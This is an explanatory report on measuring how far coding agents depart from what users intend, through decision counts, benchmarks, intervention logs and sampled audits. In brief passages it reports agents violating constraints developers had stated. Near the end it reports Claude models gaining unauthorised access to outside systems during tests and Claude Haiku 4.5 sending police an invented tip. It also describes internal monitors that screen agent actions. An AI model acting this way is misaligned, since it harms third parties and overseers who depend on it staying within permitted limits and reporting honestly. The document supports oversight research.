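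### Twelve decisions in one request

Suppose the engineer at the online shop asks an agent to "limit repeated login attempts". The agent's code contains twelve decisions.

| Decision | The agent's choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to limit | Logging in | Stated |
| What triggers the limit | Repeated attempts, not a single one | Stated |
| What happens at the limit | Further attempts fail | Stated |
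| Where to keep the counts | The shop's existing cache | Settled by the codebase |
| Which error code to return | The one the shop's other limits use | Settled by the codebase |
| Where to put the error message | The shared translation file | Settled by the codebase |
| Where to put the settings | The shop's configuration file | Settled by the codebase |
| How to record a blocked attempt | In the existing security log | Settled by the codebase |
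| How many attempts to allow | Five | Open, accepted |
| How long the block lasts | 15 minutes | Open, accepted |
| Whether a successful login resets the count | Yes | Open, accepted |
| Which attempts to count together | All attempts on one account | Open, rejected |

The engineer rejects the last choice because anyone who knows a customer's email address could lock that customer out by typing wrong passwords. The engineer wanted to count attempts by network address.

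The open count is therefore four, a third of the decisions. The mismatch rate, the share of open decisions that the user would have made differently, is one in four. Both numbers are needed to show how much the instruction left to the agent and how well the agent made those decisions.

It would be better to show the engineer the options before revealing which one the agent picked, because people may accept a working default they would not have chosen themselves.

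### When does existing code settle a choice?

The middle category needs care because agents follow existing code even when it is a poor guide. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents tasks in which one detail had two acceptable options, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. For each of the six details tested, all four agents preferred the same option when the project had no relevant examples. When all the existing code used the other option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

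The location of the examples mattered a great deal. The agents adopted the less popular option 96% of the time when three files for the feature being extended used it, but 4% of the time when the three files belonged to a similar feature elsewhere in the project. In some tests, moving a single example to a different file raised adoption from 0% to 100%.

The person counting decisions should mark a choice as settled only if the relevant parts of the codebase agree. If a shop's login page follows one convention and its password-reset page follows another, the choice is open, even though the agent will confidently pick one.

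Consistent code can also be out of date. When Zhu and colleagues wanted new code to depart from the old pattern, agents without guidance never did so in 60 trials. Agents given a code example did so in 38 of 60 trials, and those given a written rule in 59. It therefore makes sense to show the user a few of the settled choices too. If the shop's cache loses its contents at every restart, the engineer may not want login counts kept there. Such cases should have their own line in the results, because the codebase settled the choice, but not the way the user wanted.

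### Longer tasks leave more open

Let N be the number of decisions in a task, s the share that the instructions and context settle, and m the mismatch rate. Then

open decisions = N(1 − s)

mismatches = N(1 − s)m

Better guessing lowers m, which doesn't appear in the first formula. As people delegate longer tasks, N grows, so the open count rises unless s rises enough to offset it.

Suppose model A handles the login limit, which would take a skilled engineer two hours. A year later, the engineer asks model B to completely overhaul account security, which would take the engineer 20 hours.

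| | Model A, login limit | Model B, account security |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 12 | 120 |
| Open decisions per task | 4 | 30 |
| Open decisions per hour of human-equivalent time | 2 | 1.5 |
| Consequential decisions left open | 2 of 6 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Mismatch rate | 25% | 10% |
| Mismatches per task | 1 | 3 |

Model B's guesses are much more accurate, yet its work contains three choices the engineer would reject instead of one. Whether the intent gap has widened depends on the denominator used for the open count.

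The count per task is the easiest measure to understand, and it matters to the people affected by the result, but it will rise almost automatically as people delegate larger tasks. Dividing by human-equivalent time removes the effect of task size. In the example, this makes the gap appear to narrow, because the larger job includes many hours of routine work with few open choices. Dividing by time also gives the wording of an error message the same weight as a rule that can lock customers out.

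The last way is to count only consequential decisions, meaning those where a wrong choice would make the user send the work back, and report the share left open. This comes closest to the definition of the intent gap because it excludes choices where the user has no real preference. Its weakness is that someone has to judge which decisions are consequential, and should do so before seeing what the agent chose. The share of consequential decisions left open seems the best main figure for tracking a trend, with the count per task beside it.

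A model can also add decisions to a task that hasn't changed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that agents consistently write longer solutions than the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people have checked. If a new model writes twice as much code for the same request, that code will probably contain more choices.

### Running the same instruction many times

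Listing decisions takes hours of skilled work. A cheaper method is to give an agent the same instruction ten times, each time in a fresh copy of the project, and count how many different behaviours come out. Researchers run all the resulting programs on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) defines these groups as semantic clusters. It measures their spread with semantic entropy, which in bits is

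SE = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of programs in cluster j. If six of ten login limits count attempts by account, three by network address and one by both, there are three clusters and the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten behave alike, it is zero.

Three independent yes-or-no choices can combine into eight behaviours, so the number of clusters can overstate the number of open decisions. Entropy is a better measure because the entropies of independent choices add up, so three evenly split yes-or-no choices give three bits.

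The method misses any choice that the model makes the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, while the task's tests required the largest whole number. Repeated runs would suggest that this instruction leaves nothing open.

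Richter and Papadakis tested three models on short Python problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For between 23% and 55% of these problems, depending on the model and the type of flaw, the model wrote ten programs that all behaved the same way and were wrong. With the original descriptions, the figure was about 10%.

More runs help only a little. If every run so far has produced the same behaviour, the number of runs needed to conclude with confidence 1 − δ that other behaviours have a combined probability below ε is

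k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a choice that the model makes 1% of the time, k must be about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for 378 small problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a task that takes an agent half an hour would cost far more per run. If the model makes the same choice in ten runs out of ten, we can rule out only alternatives that it would choose more than about a quarter of the time, at the same confidence level. Repeated runs also can't reveal the choice the user wanted if the model never makes it.

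This blind spot can distort a trend, because a more consistent model produces fewer clusters from the same instruction. On identical ambiguous prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved the same way in all 25 runs for 52.6% of problems, while Qwen3 32B did so for 23.8%. If a company switched from Qwen3 32B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its engineers' instructions would look clearer by this method even if they hadn't changed.

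Using several different models should expose more alternatives. Lahiri treats a prompt as likely to be ambiguous wherever different models would write different programs from it. But the four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested had the same default on all six details, so models from different companies may also share a wrong assumption. Repeated runs are therefore better at showing that an instruction leaves decisions open than at showing that it is complete.

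Researchers can also use this method outside software. A research question rarely determines which statistical model to fit, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's choices, unlike a human researcher's, can be replayed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports 20 independent runs each of Claude Code and Codex on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted that hypothesis, Claude Code's verdicts shifted but its estimates did not. Comparing only the estimates would have missed this change, so researchers need to decide in advance which outputs to compare.

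### Experiments with missing details

Most experiments start from a complete set of requirements and hide some of them, so the researchers know what is missing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked the output against all 20.

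In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models are now old, but this pattern is a reason to report mismatch rates by type of decision. The login agent might reliably guess how to format an error message and still overlook the case where someone else has locked a customer out.

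Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. The rate at which models met an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for stated requirements. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A newer model can therefore have a lower mismatch rate overall but still change a default that users relied on without stating it.

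Stating every requirement also had a drawback. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19. Newer models may cope better with long lists, but an instruction that leaves fewer decisions open doesn't guarantee a result closer to what the user wanted.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified by removing details. They then tested agents with the full issue, with the short version, and with the short version plus a simulated user who could answer questions. Being able to ask questions raised success by up to 74% over the short version alone.

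The study includes two successive models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask any on 81% of the shortened issues, and Sonnet 4 on 44%. When the researchers made both models ask, Sonnet 3.5 reached up to 80% of the success rate it had with the full issues, and Sonnet 4 reached 89%. Sonnet 4 had up to 100 turns and Sonnet 3.5 only 30, which may explain part of the difference between 80% and 89%. The shortened issues were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include error messages and snippets of code.

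Removing a detail doesn't always leave a decision open, because the agent may be able to find the answer in its surroundings. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by deleting parts of longer tasks and running agents several times on each shortened version. It classed a shortened task as benign if every run succeeded, divergent if results varied, and outcome-critical if every run failed. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 15 were benign, 54 divergent and 146 outcome-critical.

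They discarded the remaining 18 because the deletion had created a new, valid task. In their example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. Discarding these cases makes sense for testing whether agents notice missing information, but a measure of the intent gap should include them. Someone who wanted users aged 18 to 34 and forgot to say so gets the wrong list every time, with nothing in the result to suggest a problem.

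The best evidence on successive models comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). They created 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks, an average of 3.8 per task, by removing information, making it vague or contradicting it. Each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution and have one right answer. The agent could not guess the answer or look it up, and could get it only by asking a simulated colleague.

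Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

Many of the gaps only became apparent during the work. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is a good reason to list decisions from the finished result, since someone reading only the instruction would probably miss most of what it leaves open.

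Newer models do much better on the same gaps. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a running leaderboard for the test, gives these scores, most with a margin of five to six points either way:

| Model family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 38.3 (Opus 4.6) | 59.0 (Opus 5.5) |
| GPT | 9.7 (GPT-5.4) | 65.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gemini | 35.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

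Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 35.3, slightly below Opus 4.6. The leaderboard doesn't show whether these scores measure solved tasks or the quality of the questions, so they are more useful for comparing models than as success rates. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and Trinh and colleagues showed that training can improve this skill, so some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks.

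Even with those caveats, the gains suggest that newer models find out more of what a user wants when someone is there to answer. They don't show how often models ask in real use, or whether anyone answers. None of these experiments can show whether people leave more unsaid as they delegate larger tasks, because the researchers fixed the number of missing details. Measuring that would require counting missing details in real delegated tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that very little open data exists on conversations between developers and coding agents.

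### Where one decision ends and the next begins

"Block for 15 minutes after five attempts" could count as one decision or two. A workable rule is to count two choices separately if the user could change one and keep the other. The engineer might want to allow ten attempts and still want the 15-minute block, so these are two decisions. Trinh and colleagues apply a similar rule when they reject any planted gap whose answer would reveal the answer to another.

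Some decisions arise only because of an earlier one. If the agent counts attempts by account, it must also decide whether "Ana@shop.com" and "ana@shop.com" are the same account. If the engineer rejects counting by account, the second decision no longer matters, and the mismatch rate should exclude it so that one wrong decision isn't counted as several.

Whoever counts the decisions must also choose whether to include those that affect only speed or tidiness. Wu's collection has 676 assumptions from 180 short programs, or 3.8 per program of about 11 lines. More than a fifth of the assumptions concern performance, such as which data structure to use. Many of these would not change the program's answers, so the repeated-run method would miss them. Leaving such choices out of both methods makes the results easier to compare, although a slow login page could matter to the shop.

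Wu had two developers check 111 of the assumptions independently. They gave the same verdict on whether an item was valid in 110 cases, but the standard measure of agreement was only 0.66. This measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Since both developers judged nearly everything valid, chance alone would produce about 97% agreement, which leaves little room to do better. They also agreed well on which of six categories each assumption belonged to (κ = 0.85).

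Both developers were checking a list that GPT-4o had written, which is easier than writing one. A proper test would have two people list the decisions in the same code without seeing each other's work. The overlap could also be used to estimate roughly how many decisions they both missed. If one person finds 12 decisions, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to overlook the same things.

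Having a model list the decisions would make it practical to count them in thousands of tasks. Wu scored models with F1, which combines the share of reference assumptions a model finds with the share of its own items that are right. The best combination of open models reached 0.82 when an item only had to fall into the right category, but 0.66 when it had to name the same decision. The models therefore identified the category of a decision, such as error handling, more reliably than the decision itself. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had also written the reference lists.

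Changing the model that lists the assumptions could create a false trend. From Wu's figures, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B listed about 390 assumptions in the 180 programs and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about 640. A company that upgraded from one to the other would count over 60% more decisions in the same code. It should use the same model for every year's tasks, or recount the old tasks whenever it switches, and have people check a sample each time. It may also help if the model that lists the assumptions comes from a different developer than the model that wrote the code, since a model might be less likely to list assumptions it would make itself.

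The agent could instead record its decisions as it works. Wu's system produces a list of assumptions along with the code, and *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps each design decision in an editable record linked to the code it affects. Such records would save a lot of time for whoever counts the decisions. But an agent can record only the decisions it recognises as decisions, and the login agent may never have considered counting by network address.

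## What do interruptions, corrections and clarifying questions show?

Usage logs are the closest thing to a continuous record of the intent gap. Listing the open decisions in one task takes hours, but a coding tool automatically stores every exchange between a person and an agent. When the engineer at the online shop types "no, count attempts by network address", the log records the unwanted choice as soon as the engineer notices it. If the agent had asked first, the log would contain that question instead.

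An intervention is a human interruption or correction while an agent is working, but researchers differ on which messages count. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, doesn't count a message as pushback if it adds information the agent could not have had. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, do count messages that supply missing context. If the engineer mentions halfway through that the shop is about to change its login provider, the two schemes would probably label the message differently. Such messages add something the instructions left out, so a measure of the intent gap should give them their own category.

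### Anthropic's study of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data on whole sessions from Claude Code, including samples of 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. The study's data from the public API, through which other companies use Anthropic's models, covers only single actions, such as editing a file, and includes a sample of 998,481 of them.

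Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude classified the difficulty and success of each session. The fall in interventions could also reflect shorter sessions. If people intervened in 9% of turns throughout, a drop from 60 turns per session to 37 would produce the same fall.

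Among users in general, interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically more often, in over 40% of sessions by the 750th session, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

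On the API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks probably leave more decisions open, so people seem to be less involved where the agent has more to decide.

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stops and interruptions. The last column below is a separate judgement about which reasons concern intent.

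| Reason | Share | Concerns intent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude stopped to** | | |
| offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Yes |
| gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | No |
| clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| get approval before acting | 11% | Partly |
| **A person interrupted because** | | |
| they had technical context or corrections to add | 32% | Partly |
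| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | No |
| they had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| they wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| they changed the requirements | 5% | Yes |

Nearly half of Claude's stops clearly concern intent. For interruptions, the share is between 5% and 37%, depending on how many of the corrections were about what the user wanted. Questions are therefore a more reliable sign of open decisions than interruptions are. But a rise in questions could mean either that instructions have become vaguer or that the agent has become better at noticing what they leave out, as the newer models did on HiL-Bench.

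### Public session logs

For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, which is the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The count may miss questions that Claude asked in ordinary text, because the published example of a clarifying stop uses a dedicated question tool.

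These rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, a period with several model releases. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The rates could have improved more than the measurements show, though modestly, because the model that labelled pushback matched human judgements in 79% of test cases. If it was equally likely to err in either direction, a true fall of ten percentage points would appear as a fall of about six.

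Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cover a longer period. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for breakdowns that were visible because a developer pushed back, and found 16,118. Breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. However, the rate was 0.132 in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools, and the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. Moving entirely from editors to the command line would therefore cut the rate by 61% even if no agent improved.

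The most common breakdown, at 38%, was an agent violating a constraint the developer had stated, which better instructions would not have prevented. Agents misread the developer's intent in 27% of breakdowns, and 44% of those misreadings followed an underspecified request, so misread, underspecified requests account for about one breakdown in eight. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The share of breakdowns involving misread intent showed no significant trend in either editors or command-line tools.

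The labels for causes are rough. Two human experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a test sample, and the model matched their final answer in 72%.

### Interventions in OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. An AI agent classified the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks may be unusually clear-cut, since it is harder to tell whether an agent succeeded when the goal was vague. The report does not define an intervention, so the figure may include routine approvals as well as corrections to the agent's course.

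Long tasks also give people more chances to step in. If the chance of an intervention is 12% in each hour of human-equivalent time, independently of the other hours, the chance of at least one in a six-hour task is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁶ = 54%

The finding is therefore compatible with long tasks needing no more steering per hour than short ones.

Counting only successful tasks can also distort a trend. Suppose an older model completes 20 of 100 tasks alone and another 20 with help, so 50% of its successes involve an intervention. A newer model completes 30 alone and 45 with help. The share of successes involving an intervention rises to 60%, even though the newer model completes 10 more tasks alone. Sorting all attempted tasks into four groups, by whether they succeeded and whether anyone intervened, would be more informative.

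### Three explanations for fewer interventions

A fall in interventions can mean that agents understand people better, that people pay less attention, or that the tasks have become easier. If we ignore interruptions that have nothing to do with the agent's choices, the number of interventions per session is

I = k × a

where k is the number of times the agent departs from what the person wants, and a is the share of those departures that the person notices and corrects during the session. With invented values for k and a, the fall at Anthropic could have come about in very different ways:

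| | Departures (k) | Share noticed (a) | Interventions | Departures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, if the agent understands better or tasks are easier | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, if people pay less attention | 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The doubled success rate on hard tasks is evidence for better understanding. But Claude judged success from the sessions, and users don't complain about problems they overlook, so inattention could make a session look more successful.

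The developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* is further evidence that people let problems pass. In the survey, 65% of respondents said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to do so more.

Users may also notice a problem and say nothing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations that went wrong, and in 50% of those with more than one user message. The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. No user replied to the new answers, so this comparison can't show how people react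 to newer models.

Even when users reply, their message may reveal little about whether the answer satisfied them. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 conversations in which people had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify those answers from the user's next message. The best method reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with 18% for guessing. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that logs of complaints miss much of the dissatisfaction.

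The evidence suggests that tasks have not become easier. According to a summary, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 among Anthropic's own engineers using Claude Code between February and August 2025, while average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions from users in general, estimates that the value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

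The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell, from 33% to 19%. Debugging often involves several rounds of "it still doesn't work", so this change alone could reduce interventions.

### Comparing interventions with later rework

Measuring later rework, meaning changes made to accepted work because it wasn't what the user had wanted, would help separate better understanding from inattention. If people are overlooking unwanted choices, many of those choices should lead to rework.

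| | Later rework falls | Later rework rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Interventions fall** | The agent understands people better, or the tasks are easier | People overlook more unwanted choices |
| **Interventions rise** | People catch more unwanted choices during the work | The agent departs from what people want more often than they can correct, perhaps because tasks have grown |

The shop could count rework in the 90 days after each task and divide it by the task's human-equivalent time. It should leave out changes needed only because the business changed its mind. This measure will still miss unwanted choices that nobody notices.

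Anthropic's fall from 5.4 to 3.3 belongs in the top row, but we can't tell which column it belongs in without published rework figures. Anthropic says in its June report that it can't observe whether people later use or discard the code from a session.

SWE-chat has a partial substitute, the share of agent-written code that survives into a commit. This share was 44% in the dataset's April release and 59% in its September release. Baumann and colleagues also found higher survival in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but they caution that this may reflect either better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The measure also misses most rework, which happens after the commit.

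Their security data show why the second measure is necessary. Users interrupted and pushed back at similar rates however much of the code the agent wrote, but a security scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per thousand lines in commits that were almost entirely the agent's and 0.15 in those that people and agents wrote together. The tasks may have differed, and a single rule about build settings produced a third of all the warnings, but intervention rates alone would still not have shown the difference.

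To separate the remaining explanations, the shop would need a few more records:

- **Task size and type**, estimated before the agent starts. If interventions fall among tasks of the same size and type, easier work is a less likely cause.
- **A close review of randomly chosen sessions without interventions.** If reviewers find as many unwanted choices as they did a year earlier, the engineers are probably overlooking them.
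- **A short reason for each intervention**, so that a slow agent doesn't count as a misunderstood request.

Random assignment would control for changes in users and tasks. *Wink* (2026) describes a live trial of a system that helps a coding agent recover from its own misbehaviour. Sessions with the system had 4.2% fewer engineer interventions than those without it. A company could run the same kind of trial to compare an old model with a new one. It would still have to track rework, because people might watch the new model less closely if it seems more competent.

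### Limits of the logs

Language models produce most of the labels in these studies, so changing the labelling model could create a false trend, as it could in counts of open decisions. Anthropic's privacy rules also prevent its researchers from manually inspecting the underlying user data. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR's study of its own staff, notes that when one agent starts another, the first agent's messages can look as if a person typed them. A spot check of 100 messages found no obvious mistakes, but the problem could grow as more people run teams of agents.

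Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Such growth, like a changing mix of tasks, can shift an average even if nobody changes their habits. If newcomers interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, for example, the overall rate would fall from 7% to 6% as newcomers' share of turns rose from half to three quarters. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem, but they gain experience as the models improve, so researchers also need to compare each new model with earlier ones among users with similar experience.

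Product design also affects the counts. Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, which gives newcomers less reason to interrupt. It also has a planning mode, in which the agent presents a plan before changing any code. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended when the agent presented its plan, though this step made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. If more people used planning mode, interruptions might rise because people were catching misunderstandings earlier.

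Another product might have an agent answer most questions in the user's place. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that asked for help 125 times while translating six programs. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of the requests, so the user saw only 29. Ten of the user's interventions clarified the task and three settled design choices. A log of human interventions would greatly understate how much guidance the agents needed, and would not show whether the agent acting for the user answered as the user would have.

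Each provider also sees only its own traffic. A user who gives up on one company's agent and finishes the job with another's may leave a log with no complaint in it. The providers' published figures aren't comparable, since Anthropic reports interventions per session and OpenAI reports the share of successful tasks with at least one intervention. Public logs cover several companies' agents, but they come from volunteers, and 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of the firm that makes the logging tool. Tang and colleagues could not compare models, because their larger source doesn't record which model was running and almost all the labelled responses in the smaller one came from Claude.

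## What can auditing a sample reveal?

Logs record only the problems that somebody noticed. An audit can find some of the others, because the auditor checks finished work more closely than the person who accepted it did. Checking everything this closely is impractical, so companies audit a sample.

The audit yield is the number of problems that auditors find per item, or per hour of auditing. If the online shop's auditors go through 500 merged pull requests and find problems in nine, the yield is 1.8%. Leaving false alarms aside, the yield per item is

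y = p × d

where p is the share of items that have a problem and d is the share of those problems that the auditors find. The yield alone therefore can't show how common problems are.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a problem | 2% | 6% |
| Share of problems the auditors find | 90% | 30% |
| Audit yield | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Problems missed per 1,000 pull requests audited | 2 | 42 |

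A shop that tracked only the yield would conclude that nothing had changed, although problems had become three times as common.

The yield per hour, or the number of problems auditors find per hour, is useful for deciding where to send them, but it is less useful for tracking trends because it also depends on how fast they work. Auditors who spend half as long on each item and find 60% as many problems in it raise their hourly yield by 20% while missing more. The yield per item depends on task size, since a pull request that represents three days of work can contain more problems than one that represents an hour. Grouping the audited items by human-equivalent time helps avoid mistaking an increase in task size for a decline in quality.

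### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditors find no problems in 500 randomly chosen pull requests. The highest yield that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the value of y that solves

(1 − y)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 0.6%. (For any large sample, 3 divided by the number of audits gives nearly the same answer.) This is a limit on problems the auditors would have found. If they find only half of the problems in front of them, the limit on the true rate is 1.2%, and if they find 30%, it is 2%. For a shop that merges 10,000 pull requests a year, a clean audit with half the problems missed is compatible with as many as 120 flawed ones.

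These limits depend on the number of audits and hardly at all on the total amount of work, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Five hundred audits give almost the same precision for 10,000 pull requests as for 10 million. Unlike most ways of checking, sampling doesn't require more audits as agents produce more work. But it only estimates how many problems there are, and someone still has to find and fix the ones outside the sample.

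Measuring a trend takes many more audits than ruling out a high rate. With nine problems in 500 audits, the 95% interval for the yield runs from about 0.8% to 3.4%. The shop would need about 2,300 audits of each model's work to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yield from 1% to 2%. At an hour per audit, that is more than a year's work for one person for each model. Common problems take far fewer audits to track, about 200 per model to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

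### Estimating what the auditors missed

The shop can estimate d by planting known problems among the audited items. If the auditors find 15 of 50 planted problems, d is about 30%, so a yield of 1.8% implies that 6% of the items have a problem. With only 50 planted problems, d could plausibly be between 18% and 45%, which puts the true rate between 4% and 10% before counting the uncertainty in the yield. The shop also needs to repeat the test for each model generation, because an unnoticed change in d can make the yield misleading, as the table above shows.

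Where planting problems is impractical, two people can audit the same items separately and estimate the total number of problems from the overlap between their lists, as with lists of unspecified decisions. The estimate can be far too low if many of the problems are subtle. Suppose there are 10 obvious problems and 20 subtle ones, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each obvious problem and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each auditor finds 11, and about eight are on both lists. The estimate is then about 11 × 11 / 8 = 15, half the true number. Planting problems avoids this error, but the planted problems are only as subtle as the people who plant them can make them.

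### Random and targeted samples

Auditors usually find more problems by looking where they expect trouble. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 pull requests either touch payments or went through review in under two minutes, and 10% of those have a problem, compared with 1% of the rest. If the auditors miss nothing, auditing 200 of the risky ones should turn up about 20 problems, while auditing a random 200 from the whole year should turn up about three.

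The targeted audit's 10% yield is about seven times the overall flaw rate of 1.45%. The audit also misses 95 of the 145 flawed pull requests, which are in the group that nobody audited. If the shop gets better at picking risky pull requests, next year's yield will rise even if the engineers and the model produce flawed ones at the same rate as before.

The shop can have both benefits by drawing a random sample within each group and weighting each group's result by its share of all items. Here that gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%, the correct overall rate. The weighting works only if the items within each group are chosen at random. Items that an auditor adds on a hunch are worth auditing, but they should be counted separately.

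Random samples fail when problems are very rare and very serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the conversations it collected from contractors who rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access, and that the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so there was no list of suspicious conversations to review. If Anthropic had read 500 of the 133 million conversations at random and found no misuse, almost 800,000 could still have involved misuse.

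Anthropic instead had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that people then read 62 conversations the scan had rated high-risk, excluding those from Anthropic's own testers, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. A scan like this could pick out a handful of cases among millions. But the more misuse the scan missed, the less reassuring its result is, and reading those 62 conversations can't show how much it missed.

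Known cases offer a partial check on whether an audit misses incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident there. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

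The four incidents worked like planted problems, but four is a small number. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like, so the scan was probably better at finding them than at finding something unfamiliar.

The result also covers only incidents of that severity. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic's reviews of evaluation transcripts also found less serious problems. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to carry out example tasks on random web pages and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police had filed it as spam. Whether such a case counts as a problem depends on the auditors' definition, which has to stay the same from year to year for the yield to show a trend.

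### Anthropic's figures on its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave some of the most detailed public figures on how a company monitors its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main numbers for August. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions over the month and blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate system checked agents' activity afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passing about 50 of the most serious to people.

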